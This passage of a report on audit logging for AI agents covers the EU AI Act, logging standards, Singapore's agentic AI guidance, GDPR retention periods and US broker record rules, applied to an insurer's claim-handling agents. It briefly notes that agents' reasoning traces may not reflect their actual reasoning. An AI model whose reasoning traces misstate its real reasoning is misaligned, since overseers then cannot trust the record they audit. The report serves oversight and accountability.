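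The customer whose €1,800 claim the agents refused at a confidence of 0.80 could therefore probably demand a review. Her request would give the insurer another trigger for escalation that doesn't depend on the agents' score.

### Standards for AI logging

Technical standards should eventually supply the detail missing from Article 12. The main one is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging. According to the scope statement in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for structuring the recorded events. Providers are meant to use it with a risk management system. The scope statement doesn't mention deliberation, reasoning text or confidence thresholds.

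*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains how the international standard fits with a European one, prEN 18229-1. The international standard supplies the technical specification, and the European one connects it to the Act. Once the EU officially recognizes the European standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the articles it covers. An authority would then have to show that the provider does not comply, which is a considerable advantage for the provider when the law is so general.

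Neither standard is finished. ISO/IEC 24970 reached its final draft in spring 2026 and was still at that stage in early September. The European standard entered public comment on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after the due date given in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, and its planned publication date is 30 May 2027. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the planned date for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970.

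If the schedule holds, that leaves providers about six months before the first deadline. Another 15-month delay would push publication of the European standard to August 2028, long after the rules start to apply to high-risk uses. The Omnibus sets fixed dates, so the duties would start without the standard. An insurer that wants to be ready should define its own log fields before the final text is published.

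### What Singapore's guidance adds

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) ask for much more specific records in the *Singapore Consensus*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They call it a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". A companion report on AI agents includes auditability among its ten principles, meaning that authorized people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run.

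Developers should log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes, and reasoning traces. The traces should show how an agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected, and how the information it retrieved affected its decisions. Deployers should protect the logs against tampering and set up alerts.

An insurer that uses hosted models often can't obtain their reasoning traces. Under a separate principle, legibility, Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that these traces don't always match the model's underlying reasoning. They still consider the traces worth keeping, which is reasonable.

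The companion report also states that whoever runs the orchestration layer (the software that starts the agents and passes work between them) should keep audit trails coherent across agents, even when the agents belong to different companies. Suppose the insurer replaces agent B with a fraud checker from an outside firm. The insurer still runs the orchestration layer, so it would have to ensure that both companies use the same claim number, that the order of entries is clear, and that the log shows what B received. It would also need a contract giving it access to B's records, because the principle gives it no right to them.

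Bengio and colleagues overstate the European rule when they conclude that regulators are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct decisions. The passage of Article 12 that they quote supports only the first of these three requirements.

They recommend relaxing human approval requirements as agents prove reliable, partly to limit alert fatigue, but they give no figure for how reliable an agent has to be. An insurer that follows this advice still needs random checks to notice if an agent later becomes less reliable.

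Singapore's government has its own *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). It is voluntary, but it is more concrete than Article 14 about when a person should step in. According to Bengio and colleagues, it asks organizations to require human approval at significant checkpoints and names four triggers:

- high-stakes decisions;
- irreversible actions;
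- outlier behavior;
- boundaries set by the user.

The list doesn't include low confidence, but the insurer could add it as a boundary. A payment that nobody can recover would need approval even at a confidence of 0.99. Under the framework, organizations should also track each agent's behavior and establish who is accountable for that agent, so the insurer would need a responsible person for each of A, B and C.

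### How long should the insurer keep the log?

Rules on evidence usually set a minimum period, while privacy law limits how long a company may keep personal data:

| Rule | Covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Logs of high-risk systems | At least six months |
| GDPR | Personal data | No longer than the purpose requires |
| US securities rule 17a-4 | Brokers' business communications | At least three years |

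The AI Act's six-month retention period for logs is a default. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 19 requires a period that suits the system's purpose, and other laws, especially those on personal data, can override it. The GDPR lets a company refuse to erase data that it needs to meet a legal obligation. Neither law gives an exact date for deletion. datenschutz-notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats the six months as a legal baseline for planning, which seems sensible. Financial firms may have to keep their logs for longer, because Article 19 makes the logs part of the records they keep under financial services law.

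Six months may be too short to set a threshold. With 16 random checks a day, the insurer collects only about 100 checked refusals in that time. If three of those were wrong, it would need 153 checked refusals to show an error rate of at most 5%. The insurer could check refusals more often or keep the results for longer.

To keep the results for longer, the insurer could store the full text until the period for complaints and lawsuits has passed, then keep only the scores, the type of decision and the outcome. If nobody can link these to a customer, the GDPR no longer applies to them. But a claim number, or an unusual amount with an exact date, could still identify someone. For evidence stored outside the company, Brömme recommends using only hashes and leaving the personal data in controlled storage.

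The insurer also needs a way to stop deletion. Under the Omnibus, the EU's AI Office can order operators it supervises directly to retain any data it considers necessary for an investigation. An automatic routine that deletes everything on day 183 could destroy that data after such an order arrives.

### A comparison with US brokers

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 sets a stricter duty. Until early 2023, it required brokers to store electronic records in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. Brokers can now choose instead a system with a complete audit trail, which must record every change and deletion, with the time and the person responsible, so that an examiner can recreate the original record.

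The rule is much more specific than Article 12 about protection against alteration. It also covers internal communications about the broker's business, which could be a basis for preserving messages between agents, although it was written for messages between people. Like a hash chain, it can't reveal events the system never recorded.

A European insurer couldn't adopt the rule unchanged. The audit-trail option requires that the original entry can be recreated, and destroying the encryption key to honor a customer's erasure request would make that impossible. Before destroying the key, the insurer would have to establish whether it had a legal ground to keep the entry, and log the reason for its decision.
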